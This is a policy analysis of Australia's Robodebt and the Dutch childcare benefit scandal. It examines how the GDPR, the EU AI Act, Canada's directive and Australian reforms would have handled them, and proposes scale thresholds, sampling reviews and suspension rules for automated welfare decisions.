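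Robodebt's online version would have met these conditions whenever a recipient did not reply or confirmed the tax office's figure, because no officer was involved in those cases. The manual version of 2015–16 probably would not have, since officers handled the files.

One exception to Article 22, however, permits fully automated decisions that a law authorises, provided the law also lays down "suitable measures" to protect people's rights. Australia's social security legislation might have qualified. It let the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treated the results as the department head's own. The government could have argued that free reviews and appeals were suitable measures. A court might have replied that no law authorised averaging, but that objection is to averaging itself and would apply equally if an official had done the calculation.

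The GDPR expressly gives people a right to human intervention when an automated decision is based on a contract or their consent. For decisions authorised by law, it mentions human intervention only in its preamble and lets the legislature choose the safeguards. Under the GDPR, Robodebt might therefore have continued as long as recipients could ask for a person to intervene afterwards, which they largely could already.

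The Dutch act that implements the GDPR uses the same exception broadly. It lets public bodies make fully automated decisions in the public interest unless these rest on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Routine recoveries of childcare benefit by software would generally fall within the exception, but the risk-scoring model would not, because it was profiling. However, Article 22 covers only decisions, and the model produced a score.

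### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. In that case, a lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. If the court had agreed, the woman would have been left without protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

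This ruling is of limited help to Dutch parents because the officials who checked applications did not know the scores, so they cannot have relied on them when judging a parent's documents. But the score did determine which parents they checked, and some new applicants then waited months for their first payment. The best argument for applying Article 22 to the model is probably that the selection itself significantly affected parents.

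Carney argues that using a tool to select people for investigation should not count as a decision that a person can appeal, because the algorithm does no harm beyond identifying a possible fraud and only replaces a choice that an investigator would otherwise make. He still wants regulators to check such tools for bias. His reasoning does not fully fit the Dutch model, because selection there delayed people's payments.

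Even if Article 22 had applied, it would have required a person to choose which files to examine. Parents whose files that person chose would still have faced the full-repayment rule.

The number of people affected matters elsewhere in the GDPR. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before processing that is likely to pose a high risk, and the data protection authorities' guidelines list large-scale processing as one sign of such a risk. This assessment is a form of rule-level review, but it depends on the organisation carrying it out in time, and the Dutch tax authority did not do so.

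### Why the EU AI Act would have missed Robodebt

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that follow only rules that people have written. Robodebt worked that way, so it was almost certainly not AI under the Act, and the Act's duties would not have applied. They might have applied if the department had gone ahead with its early idea of using AI.

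The Dutch model is a much clearer case for coverage because it learned from past applications. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some very simple prediction methods, and a lawyer for the tax authority might have tried to rely on that exclusion. But a regularly retrained model with a few dozen indicators looks like the kind of system the Act was meant to cover.

The Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but not systems that profile people. The Dutch model profiled people, so it would still have been high-risk even if the authority had said it only did preparatory work.

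High-risk status brings several duties that bear on the Dutch case:

- The developer must examine the training data for possible bias.
- People who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. They must also understand the danger of trusting it too much.
- A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm it could do them.

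Officials who never learned why the model had selected a file could not have provided this kind of oversight. Someone else in the authority could have done so by studying the model's selections as a whole, which might have exposed the role of nationality and low income years earlier. But the Act does not require a person to make each decision, and an official already decided whether these parents had to repay. The rights assessment might have drawn attention to the size of the debts that followed a check, but it would not have obliged anyone to change the full-repayment rule.

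The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the Commission adds new uses to the high-risk list, it must consider whether harm could affect many people, but an agency running a listed system has the same duties however many applicants it scores.

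### Canada's questionnaire

Canada comes closest to requiring a human decision in the cases that matter most. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, binds federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software with fixed rules, so it would have applied to both Robodebt and the Dutch model.

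Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Each answer is worth points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the system's impact level.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Minor, reversible and brief | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | Software |
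| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person |

The questions cover topics such as whether the clients are vulnerable, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and where the data come from. None covers how many people the system will affect. A program that makes one kind of decision about 500 people can get the same score as one that makes it about 500,000.

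A second set of questions covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people and testing the data. This work may be useful, and if it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points, the department can take 15 per cent off its impact score. For a debt program that scores 58 per cent, the deduction lowers the score to 49.3 per cent. That moves the program from level III to level II, where software may make the final decision in each case without an official.

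It is uncertain whether Robodebt would have been rated level II or level III. Its clients were often vulnerable, the debts were large compared with their incomes, and the software replaced officials, all of which point towards level III. However, the department would have filled in the form itself. In 2015 it believed, or at least maintained, that reviews and appeals would correct wrong debts, so it might well have called the effects reversible and reached level II.

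At level III, an official would have had to decide each debt. This would probably have stopped the scheme in its planned form, because the expected savings depended on doing without staff. If the department had found the staff anyway, officers following the same guidance could still have applied averages to everyone who did not reply, as they did in 2015–16. The directive's requirement that departments consult their lawyers from the concept stage of an automation project might have helped more. Robodebt's planners did consult theirs in January 2015, but not about whether averaging was lawful.

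The Dutch scheme would already have met the level III requirement, because officials made the final decision in the files the model selected. The directive's duties to test for bias and publish the assessment would have been more useful there.

Carney rejects risk levels for welfare altogether. His example is income apportionment, where the error in any one fortnight was usually small. An assessor looking at a single decision would call it low-risk, even though the method affected a very large number of debts. He also doubts that officials can judge which losses matter to people living on very little, because an accusation of debt may distress someone with almost no money more than it would a wealthier person. Both objections apply to the Canadian form, which measures how serious a decision is for a person but not how often the department will make it.

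### What Australia has promised and done

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider legislation creating one consistent framework for automation in government services. It said people should have a clear path to review, departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it suggested creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions, technically and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

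Neither recommendation requires an official to make any decision. Carney notes that the commission called human judgement a vital part of social security and wrote that a person should ideally make the final decision in some cases. But the duties it recommended were to publish and to audit.

Those duties could have mattered a great deal for Robodebt. Even the lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid and the experienced barrister Peter Hanks, who worked on the two Federal Court cases, did not know the details of the method. If the department had published its business rules in 2016, any welfare lawyer could have read that the program would average the earnings of people who did not reply. In the Netherlands, publishing the model would have revealed the nationality indicator. It would not have helped with the full-repayment rule, which was already public in the Council of State's rulings.

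In November 2023, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only "in principle", which meant that it might pursue the same aim by other means or needed to consider the matter further (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). It committed to a "comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for automated decisions. The Royal Commission had also suggested, in a closing observation, repealing the exemption that shields cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, but the government refused.

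The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024, spoke with 46 organisations and received just over 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the paper for leaving out the question of who would monitor and enforce the rules. The department also asked how to balance openness against protecting sensitive information about business processes, although the Royal Commission had called for openness without this qualification. After the 2025 election the government put more emphasis on productivity and dropped its plan for a separate AI law.

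In July 2026, the Australian government returned to automated decision-making and promised a framework for federal agencies. The Attorney-General would lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026), Kate Chaney, the independent MP who had earlier criticised the anti-corruption inquiry, welcomed the announcement but warned that "the devil will be in the detail".

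Kate Chaney had already proposed a framework in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (2026), and on 7 September she introduced a bill based on it. The bill would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, a human power to override them, and a right to a fast review (*Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would also create a public register of automated systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman. There is good reason for a register because at least 23 agencies were using automated decisions and only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

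Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, an article on the bill, says the government had made no commitment to safeguards. This overlooks the July promise, though that promise gives welfare recipients no rights. Private members' bills rarely pass in Australia without government support, and this one had only reached its second reading on the day Chaney introduced it, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

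A binding rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act. An organisation will have to disclose in its privacy policy if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. Carney points out that the organisation does not have to disclose how the program works. Human Services could have complied by saying that it used computers to compare income records, without revealing that it averaged income.

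### Carney's test of the reforms

To test whether the reforms since 2023 would stop another Robodebt, Carney imagines two new welfare programs. One is identical to Robodebt except that it is lawful. The other uses machine learning or a language model, and ministers find its promised savings equally attractive. He makes the first program lawful because Robodebt ended only when it reached a court on a point of law. A court might never get the chance to end a program that produced wrong debts through a factual or mathematical error.

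He then considers what happens after a wrong decision. The affected person must first discover that a computer made it, and he finds the protections at this step weak. Agencies have to publish statements about their use of AI, but a 2026 evaluation found that compliance was patchy. If the crucial details were in cabinet papers, they would stay secret.

The person must then seek review. Carney thinks the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, has largely closed the loophole that let the department hide its losses. It can publish anonymised versions of important rulings, and its president can send significant cases to a panel of senior members whose decisions other members must take into account. But he doubts the new tribunal can do much for most people, because so few Robodebts reached the old one.

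Next, somebody has to notice that one person's problem affects other people too. The tribunal's president can now report systemic issues to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, which advises on the review system. A department then has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal made its first referral, about income apportionment, in December 2024, but the council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

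The last step, correcting the problem for everyone, still depends on the government. Carney concludes that individuals are better protected than before, but that the reforms do too little about large-scale harm or the budget pressures that produced Robodebt. He expects little from promises to consult the public in advance, because governments keep big savings measures secret until they announce them. He wants a regulator that can investigate without waiting for complaints and can enforce its findings.

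The reforms would probably work better against an exact repeat than against his imagined programs. If the present system had existed when Carney first ruled against averaging in March 2017, the tribunal could have published his ruling and referred the problem, and the department would have had to respond by about the middle of the year. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts 220,439 reviews of recipients under the first online version and 928,751 under the two that followed. About four-fifths of the online reviews came under the later versions, so even a three-month process could have prevented most of them. This assumes that the department would have accepted Carney's ruling, which none of the reforms guarantees.

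A legal requirement for judgement in each case has already failed to prevent automated penalties in Australia. The country's targeted compliance framework penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their payments. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law to make cancelling a payment discretionary instead of automatic. The department did not update its software, which went on cancelling payments automatically for years. The tribunal did not detect this, and Carney reports that the department took ten months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem.

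### The dispute over disability support

The most recent Australian dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. In December 2025, news broke that the agency running it planned to automate much of the process for setting people's support plans from mid-2026. In *A statement on NDIS plan automation* (2025), the independent MP Andrew Wilkie objected that the Royal Commission had called for more oversight of automated decisions, not less. He also mentioned complaints about similar changes in aged care.

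For most of a year, an automated tool determined aged care support packages, and officials could not override results they believed were wrong. According to Kate Chaney, the government allowed corrections only after complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and then only where a result was "clearly incorrect".

A government bill to slow the growth of NDIS spending then gave the agency legal authority to automate. The May budget had forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years (SBS News, *NDIS reforms set to become law*, 2026). In a June article, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argued that the bill extended automation beyond simple decisions and removed many of the protections that apply when a person decides. In a submission on the bill, UTS added that automation may be inappropriate where it makes it difficult or impossible to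 assess whether a decision is lawful.

The Department of Health's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) gives the government's answer and describes the bill as it stood in July. The provisions it listed for automation mainly concern payment claims and sorting supports into groups. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. Having officials check every claim would be impractical, because even one minute on each would take 11,000 hours, or the working day of almost 1,500 people.

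A program may make decisions that involve discretion or judgement only under a published set of rules, and only if the agency's chief executive believes that a computer can establish the relevant circumstances objectively. In the memorandum's example, some circumstances always lead to "yes", others always lead to "no", and a person decides the rest. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and existing rights of review remain. Any notice the law requires must state that a computer program took the action.

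The list did not include the provisions for setting budgets in the new support plans, which begin in April 2027 at the earliest. The Department of Health explains that the agency had not yet worked out how far to automate them. The minister can add provisions later by an instrument that Parliament can disallow. Critics are therefore right that the law leaves room to automate decisions about how much support someone gets, although it did not itself automate them.

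These safeguards would not have sent Robodebt cases to a human. The program checked whether the tax data exceeded the reported income and whether the person had replied by the deadline. A computer can establish both objectively, even if the conclusion drawn from them is unsound. The chief executive would also have had to take all reasonable steps to ensure that a person could lawfully have made the same decision, and a proper legal check would have shown that averaging was unlawful. Failing to take those steps would not by itself have made the decisions invalid, although people could still have challenged them in court on other grounds.

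Publication might have been the more effective safeguard. The agency must post its proposed rules for such decisions on its website seven days before adopting them. A week is short, but a rule that treated a recipient's failure to reply as proof of steady earnings would have been public from the start.

Parliament passed the bill in August 2026. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) described a vote that dozens of politicians missed, amid official denials about automation. How much of the budget-setting process the agency hands to software will depend on what the minister adds to the list.

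### The rules compared

The table treats each rule as if it had been in force throughout both schemes.

| Rule | What triggers it | Robodebt | Dutch scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Covers debts raised without an officer, but a law with safeguards could permit them | Requires a person to select files only if the model's selection counts as a decision |
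| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI used to assess, grant or reclaim essential benefits | Does not apply, because the program followed fixed rules | Requires oversight and a rights assessment for the model, but not a human decision in each case |
| Canadian directive | Impact level III or IV | Requires a person to decide each debt at level III, but not at level II | Officials already made the final decision |
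| Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 | Automated decisions in government services | Require no human decision, but publication would have exposed averaging | Require no human decision, but publication would have exposed the nationality indicator |
| Australian privacy duty | Programs that make significant decisions or contribute substantially to them | Requires only a general disclosure | Requires at most a general disclosure |
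| Chaney's bill | High-risk automated decisions | Requires a power to override and a right to review | Adds little, because officials already took part |
| NDIS automation rules | Decisions involving judgement that do not fit published, objective rules | Require no person when a recipient fails to reply, but the rule must be public | Add no human decision, because officials already judged the documents |

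## Setting a scale threshold with the figures from the two cases

No existing rule requires a human decision above a set number of people, so there is no evidence of how a scale threshold works in practice. The published figures can still show which thresholds the two schemes would have crossed, and when. None of the inquiries made the calculations below, which use the published counts, despite their limits, and assumed thresholds and costs.

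### One debt or all of them

The expected harm from a program is the number of decisions, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the average harm from a wrong one.

Robodebt produced 794,000 debts averaging about A$2,205. If the law had required an official to decide any debt above A$5,000, software could still have raised most of the debts alone, because the average was less than half that amount. Suppose instead that the law had required a human decision once a program's expected harm reached A$100 million. If just one debt in ten had been entirely wrong, the harm would have been 794,000 × 0.1 × A$2,205, or about A$175 million. An error rate of 5.7 per cent would have reached the threshold.

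CAF 11, the Dutch fraud team's investigation of parents at one childminding agency, gives the opposite result. About €2.4 million a year was at stake for 232 families, or roughly €10,300 each. A threshold of €5,000 per decision would have caught the typical case, but a threshold of €100 million in total would have missed the whole investigation, even if every decision was wrong.

The error rate is the hardest part of the formula to estimate because nobody knows it before a program starts, and an agency that wants to go ahead has a reason to guess low. A threshold on the total money at stake avoids this problem by assuming that every decision could be wrong, but only to decide whether to review the program.

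That assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because software repeats its mistakes. Two programs might each raise A$1.75 billion in debts, one using clerks who make unrelated mistakes in 5 per cent of cases and the other using a single rule that has a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful. The expected harm is about A$88 million for both. But the clerks would almost certainly cause about that much harm, while the rule would probably cause none but could cause A$1.75 billion. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Carney cites, wants regulators to give the worst outcomes more weight than a simple average does.

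The formula also treats A$10 lost by a million people as equal to A$10,000 lost by a thousand. Carney, citing the sociologist W.G. Runciman's research from the 1960s, points out how much a debt can hurt someone with very little money, and the formula leaves this out. So a threshold on the total needs a separate test for severe harm to individuals.

### When each trigger would have fired

The table compares five possible triggers. The three-month figure for Robodebt is A$3,445, using the benefit of A$530 a fortnight assumed in earlier examples.

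| Trigger | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 people affected in a year | March 2015, from the planned number of reviews | Probably every year, from ordinary settlements |
| 100 million (A$ or €) at stake in total | March 2015, from the forecast savings | Probably every year for the whole benefit, never for CAF 11 alone |
| Cases triple within a year | March 2015 from the plan, or about February 2016 from letters sent | Unclear, because the 2009 rule made debts larger but not necessarily more numerous |
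| Some debts exceed three months' benefit | Probably during the 2015 pilot, from the debt amounts | 2009, from the first full-year repayments |
| At least 50 appeals decided, a third of them successful | Probably 2017, from tribunal decisions | Uncertain, because the rate was close to a third |

In Australia, the best information was available at the start. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the commission's overview, shows that the proposal drafted by 3 March 2015 included 866,857 reviews and gross savings of A$1.1 billion. Three weeks before the cabinet committee approved the scheme, officials therefore had the figures needed for a trigger based on people or money. The same figures imply savings of only A$1,269 per review, which would not have worried anyone looking at one case at a time.

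A trigger based on growth can also use forecasts, but it is less useful if it relies on annual counts after the fact. The last stage of the online system's limited release in 2016 involved about 1,000 recipients. The department then began sending 20,000 letters a week, so several hundred thousand letters could have gone out before an annual count showed the increase. A weekly count would have shown it immediately.

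A threshold based on the number of people affected works badly in the Netherlands because households there are routinely asked to repay benefits. Kok, Heil and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel*, an evaluation for the finance ministry, found that 1.4 million of the 6.3 million households with benefits had to repay something in 2020. About 130,000 had trouble doing so, mostly those who owed a lot. If an official spent an hour on every repayment, the work would take 875 staff-years annually, at 1,600 hours per staff-year. Spending an hour on each of the 130,000 households that had trouble would take 81 staff-years. The authority cannot know in advance who will struggle, but it can use the amount each household owes as a reasonable substitute.

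The severity trigger is therefore the most useful for the Dutch case. The full-repayment rule was designed to take back a whole year's benefit, so the authority could have seen the problem in the first demand it issued under the rule, or by working through one example on paper.

### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Successful appeals are an attractive trigger because they come from outside the agency, but they come late. In the 2015 pilot, reviewers changed seven of the eight decisions they looked at (88 per cent), but eight cases are too few to justify stopping a program. Carney's first ruling against averaging came on 8 March 2017, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Nearly 100,000 people already had averaged debts by then.

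Acting late would still have been much better than never acting. The Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews under just the version of the scheme that began in February 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

However, few people appeal, and the number who do is a poor guide to how many have a good case. *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023) puts the share of wrong Robodebts that the tribunal corrected at 0.05 per cent. A trigger should therefore use the share of decided appeals that succeed, not the share of all decisions that are overturned.

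Even the success rate of appeals depends on what counts as a success. *Procesrechtelijke lessen uit de Toeslagenaffaire* (Schuurmans, 2021) discusses figures that the Dutch district courts collected for 2010 to 2019. The courts upheld slightly more than a third of the appeals about childcare benefit. In 30 per cent of those, they left the effect of the authority's decision in place, usually because the authority had since given better reasons, so only about 24 per cent of appeals changed the parent's position.

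Parents also withdrew about a quarter of their appeals. Many probably could not find a lawyer or did not pay the court fee. But the courts thought that the tax authority often did not review a file properly until shortly before the hearing, and then had to concede. If a parent withdraws after such a concession, the statistics do not record the win. A workable trigger would have to count concessions as successful appeals, including in Australia, where the department could end a court case by recalculating the debt.

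A low success rate for appeals doesn't show that a scheme is reliable if judges apply the same bad rule as the agency. From 2011, every parent who lost at the Council of State because of a small gap in the records lowered that rate and made the Dutch scheme look more reliable.

### Every case, a sample or the rule

A law that requires "a human decision" has to specify what the human decides. Spending an hour reviewing each of the 794,000 Robodebts would have taken about 496 staff-years, or some 110 full-time employees over the four and a half years from mid-2015 to November 2019. At A$120,000 per employee per year, the reviews would have cost A$60 million, about 3 per cent of the value of the debts.

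An hour is enough to read a file and ring the recipient, but not to track down payroll records from a former employer. When Australian staff later recalculated old debts for the income apportionment sample, they took an average of 6 hours 11 minutes per debt. At that pace, checking the Robodebts would have taken about 3,070 staff-years and cost A$368 million, or 21 per cent of the debts' value. The government could have afforded the one-hour check easily and the full investigation with some difficulty, but either would have reduced the savings it had promised.

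The requirement would have added almost no cost for the Dutch debts that followed a check, because officials were already deciding them. For the same reason, it would probably have added little protection.

Random samples take far less staff time. If 5 per cent of decisions are wrong, the chance that 59 randomly chosen files are all correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent, so a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. At 6 hours 11 minutes per file, reviewing it would take 365 hours, less than a quarter of a staff-year. If only 1 per cent of decisions were wrong, reviewers would need 299 files to have the same chance of finding an error.

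A small sample can reveal signs of a problem but can't show that a program is safe. If reviewers find no errors in 59 files, the error rate is probably below 5 per cent, but in a program the size of Robodebt that could still mean almost 40,000 wrong debts. If they find one error, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to as high as 9 per cent.

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise an error. Suppose a reviewer in 2017 had received 59 Robodebt files along with the department's guidance. They might have checked that the program had used the right person's tax data, divided the total by the right number of fortnights and applied the correct benefit rate. An averaged debt could have passed all of these checks. If the reviewer had instead asked what evidence showed the person's earnings in each fortnight, a debt based only on the average would have failed. About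 76 per cent of people in the online system had averaged debts by January 2017, so three random files would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one averaged debt.

The legal questions went beyond the main calculation. According to the Royal Commission's overview, the letters told people "You need to tell us" about their income, although the department had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. Apparently, no one had considered what justified the 10 per cent penalty either. A lawyer who read one complete file, from first letter to final demand, could have objected separately to the calculation, the letters and the penalty.

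Reviewing the rule therefore gives the most benefit for the effort of the three options for Robodebt. It might take a good lawyer a few weeks, however many people the rule affects. The result is less certain for the full-repayment rule, because a lawyer could have argued either way before 2011, and the case law supported the authority afterwards. A reviewer who considered only settled law would have approved the €190 case. Reviewers also need to ask how large a debt the rule can produce from a small, honest mistake.

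### Split programs and small ones

An agency can divide its work into pieces that each stay below a threshold, whether or not it intends to evade the rule. The government first planned Robodebt for three financial years, then added two more in its 2015 mid-year budget update and three more the year after. The scheme also had several names. An MP told the Tweede Kamer that there were 170 CAF cases and that the advisory committee had studied the first of them, CAF 11. If the others had each involved 232 families, as CAF 11 did, they would have affected about 39,000 families, but no single investigation would have reached a threshold of 1,000.

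The remedy is to count everyone whose case depends on the same rule, whatever the project is called, and to add up the numbers over several years. Agencies will argue about what counts as the same rule, so an outside body should decide, such as the one the Royal Commission suggested for auditing automated decisions.

Authorities can also split up one person's case. The Dutch authority sent parents several decisions for each year. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the judicial division of the Council of State, explains in its review of its own rulings that these decisions usually came one after another and did not reach the judges together in one case. A family that lost the average benefit of €4,700 for three years in a row would owe €14,100, but a threshold of €5,000 per decision would miss all three demands. Severity should therefore be measured per household, over the whole period for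 which the authority can reclaim money.

A threshold based on the number of people affected will miss small programs that ruin a few people. CAF 11 shows why the severity trigger has to work independently of scale. That trigger should require a person to review each case, since spending an hour on each of the 232 families would have taken one official about six weeks.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

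Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from software and override good advice. He also thought the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and shifting blame from the people who chose a system to the staff who operate it. He proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

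The sampling formula shows how much his first point matters. If reviewers notice only half of the errors in the files they check, they need 119 files instead of 59 for the same chance of finding one. If they notice one in ten, they need 598. If they were trained to treat the error as correct, as with income apportionment, no sample is large enough for them to find it.

Green's criticism is most damaging to a rule that requires a person to approve every case. An official approving thousands of averaged debts under time pressure will soon stop reading them. An agency could measure this by mixing in files with known errors and recording how many its reviewers catch, which would also provide the evidence Green asks for.

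A single review of the rule is less prone to habit, but his second point still applies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes how officials misled the Ombudsman's office before he decided in April 2017 that Robodebt complied with the law. His decision gave the scheme an independent endorsement it did not deserve.

### Ministers had approved Robodebt

Robodebt would have passed any threshold that required only a decision by someone senior, because a committee of senior ministers had approved it. The proposal they approved did not mention averaging. The information a reviewer receives therefore matters more than the reviewer's rank.

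The Royal Commission recommended that each budget proposal state whether the government needs to change the law to carry it out lawfully, which is a different question from whether Parliament must authorise the spending. Any legal advice on this would have to accompany the proposal, with a statement on whether the government's own solicitor agrees. Agencies would also have to document the assumptions behind their savings and give them to the finance department.

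Checking those assumptions could have exposed Robodebt even without the legal advice. Officials had supposedly changed the plan to satisfy Social Services, yet the number of reviews stayed at 866,857 and the forecast savings fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission thought that, given these figures, nobody closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped. A finance official who asked how the department would review so many people with so few staff would have come close to discovering that the plan still relied on averaging.

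A proposal above the threshold should also include the program's actual rules and a few worked examples. One obvious example is a person who worked for half the year and then correctly claimed benefits. A minister could see, without knowing social security law, that this person should not owe almost A$7,000.

Officials might resist this for a political reason. To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively, and the Royal Commission expected Parliament and the public to oppose that.

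### Dutch judges had reviewed the cases

The Dutch case is harder for supporters of a threshold to answer, because officials decided the cases and judges reviewed many of them. That review did not prevent the harm, partly because the cases looked minor. Childcare benefit cases made up 1.4 per cent of the district courts' administrative cases, so some judges saw one only occasionally. Panels of several judges heard fewer than 1 per cent of them, compared with the usual 5 to 10 per cent in administrative law. Schuurmans suggests that courts should choose the procedure partly by how much a decision affects someone's life, and be especially careful with small groups of cases.

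Judges also could rule only on what each parent had challenged. No parent complained to the Council of State about risk profiles or the use of nationality, so its judges never ruled on them.

Two district courts resisted. The Rotterdam court did so openly, and in 2014 even refused to apply the ministry's regulation and policy rule. The Council overturned its rulings. The court in The Hague never challenged the Council's interpretation, but assessed parents' evidence more generously. The tax authority was less likely to appeal against a ruling that other parents could not use, so this method often worked, but only for the parent concerned.

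Schuurmans, who is also a substitute judge in Rotterdam but heard no benefit cases there, thinks the legal system needs both approaches. She argues that if courts only adjust individual outcomes, people have to sue to get justice, which fails those least able to do so. In her view, closer scrutiny of the regulations and policy rules could have spared parents much of their suffering. She also criticises judges for routinely repairing the authority's poor decisions themselves, because the authority then never had to fix how it made them.

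This supports requiring someone to review the rule, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would have reached the right answer. The Council's judges debated the full-repayment rule in 2014 and 2016, knew that the gaps had become smaller, and kept it. A threshold would have prompted a review around 2009, before there was any case law to defend. That would have made the right answer more likely, but many parents in the files from those years had no proof of payment at all, and a reviewer might have thought the rule fair.

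### Carney on speed, risk levels and early controls

Carney's main argument about scale is that automation in social security harms people faster than complaints can stop it. He calculates that only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. At that rate, even if all 20,000 letters sent in a week had led to debts, they would have produced ten appeals, probably months later. He therefore wants a regulator that does not wait for complaints.

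One of Carney's objections to sorting welfare programs by risk level is that tiny errors can add up to mass harm, which supports counting the people affected. He would replace risk levels with rules about harm. The list of harms he finds most suitable, by Colin Watson and colleagues, includes the time and money people spend dealing with an online system and their loss of control over their own affairs. Carney notes that the list leaves out the scale and speed of automation, a gap that a threshold could fill.

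But a threshold is also a kind of risk level. A threshold of 50,000 people would exclude a program that affects 49,000, and Carney would presumably object to that too. The best answer is to use the threshold only to add duties. Every automated welfare decision should still come with reasons, published rules and a right to review, however few people it affects.

He is also sceptical of controls that apply before a program starts. He thinks public hearings before an independent body, like those for planning permission, would probably protect people well enough, but cost, delay and politics have always ruled them out. Consultation is easier to arrange, but he expects governments to use it to win approval for decisions they have already made. It would mean more if the people affected could choose whether to automate at all. Since budget secrecy prevents consultation before the announcement, he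 suggests launching large programs as trials that the government can still change, and making the finance department accept that savings may shrink.

This is a serious problem for triggers that depend on forecasts. In March 2015 only insiders knew about the 866,857 reviews, and they were leaving income averaging out of the proposal. A count after the launch, by an outside body with access to the actual numbers, would be harder to manipulate. The trial Carney suggests would not be enough without such a count, because Robodebt had a pilot too, and the department did not properly evaluate it before going ahead.

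### Automatic suspension

A review does little good if the program keeps running during it. At 20,000 letters a week, another 240,000 letters would have gone out during a 12-week review. The law could instead suspend new debts automatically once a trigger is met.

Suspension would have cost the government little in the Robodebt case. Parliament had abolished the six-year time limit for recovering welfare debts in 2016, so the department could have collected any genuine debts later. The Royal Commission wanted the limit restored, but even with the limit in place, a 12-week pause would have affected only debts about to expire.

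The department paused the online system in January 2017, then restarted it with averaging still in place. So the law should also set a condition for ending a suspension. It could, for example, require a published opinion from a lawyer outside the agency that the rule is lawful, including the facts the opinion relies on.

In the Netherlands, suspension would have required the authority to keep paying benefits, because the damage in CAF 11 began when it stopped the families' payments. Even if none of the families had been entitled to anything, continuing the payments for 12 weeks would have lost the authority about €550,000.

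The Royal Commission recommended a narrower form of suspension, in which Services Australia stops recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. This is worth having, but it doesn't help people who never saw the letter or who assume the government must be right.

### Making the agency prove the debt

Putting the burden of proof on the agency would protect people without any threshold. The *Submission* to the Royal Commission by AUSCL, a society for computing and law, and the UNSW Allens Hub, a university research centre, proposes building this requirement into the software. It also says the agency should tell people which rules, evidence and assumptions it used. In the submission's example, a Robodebt letter would have stated that the department had assumed a steady income. Many recipients could have seen at once that this was wrong.

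In the department's 2015 trial of Robodebt, about 80 per cent of cases relied on the tax data alone. If the software had been unable to create a debt without evidence for each fortnight, those cases would have gone no further unless someone obtained the payroll records. The law already required such evidence, and the department ignored that requirement for four years, but a block built into the software would have been harder to ignore.

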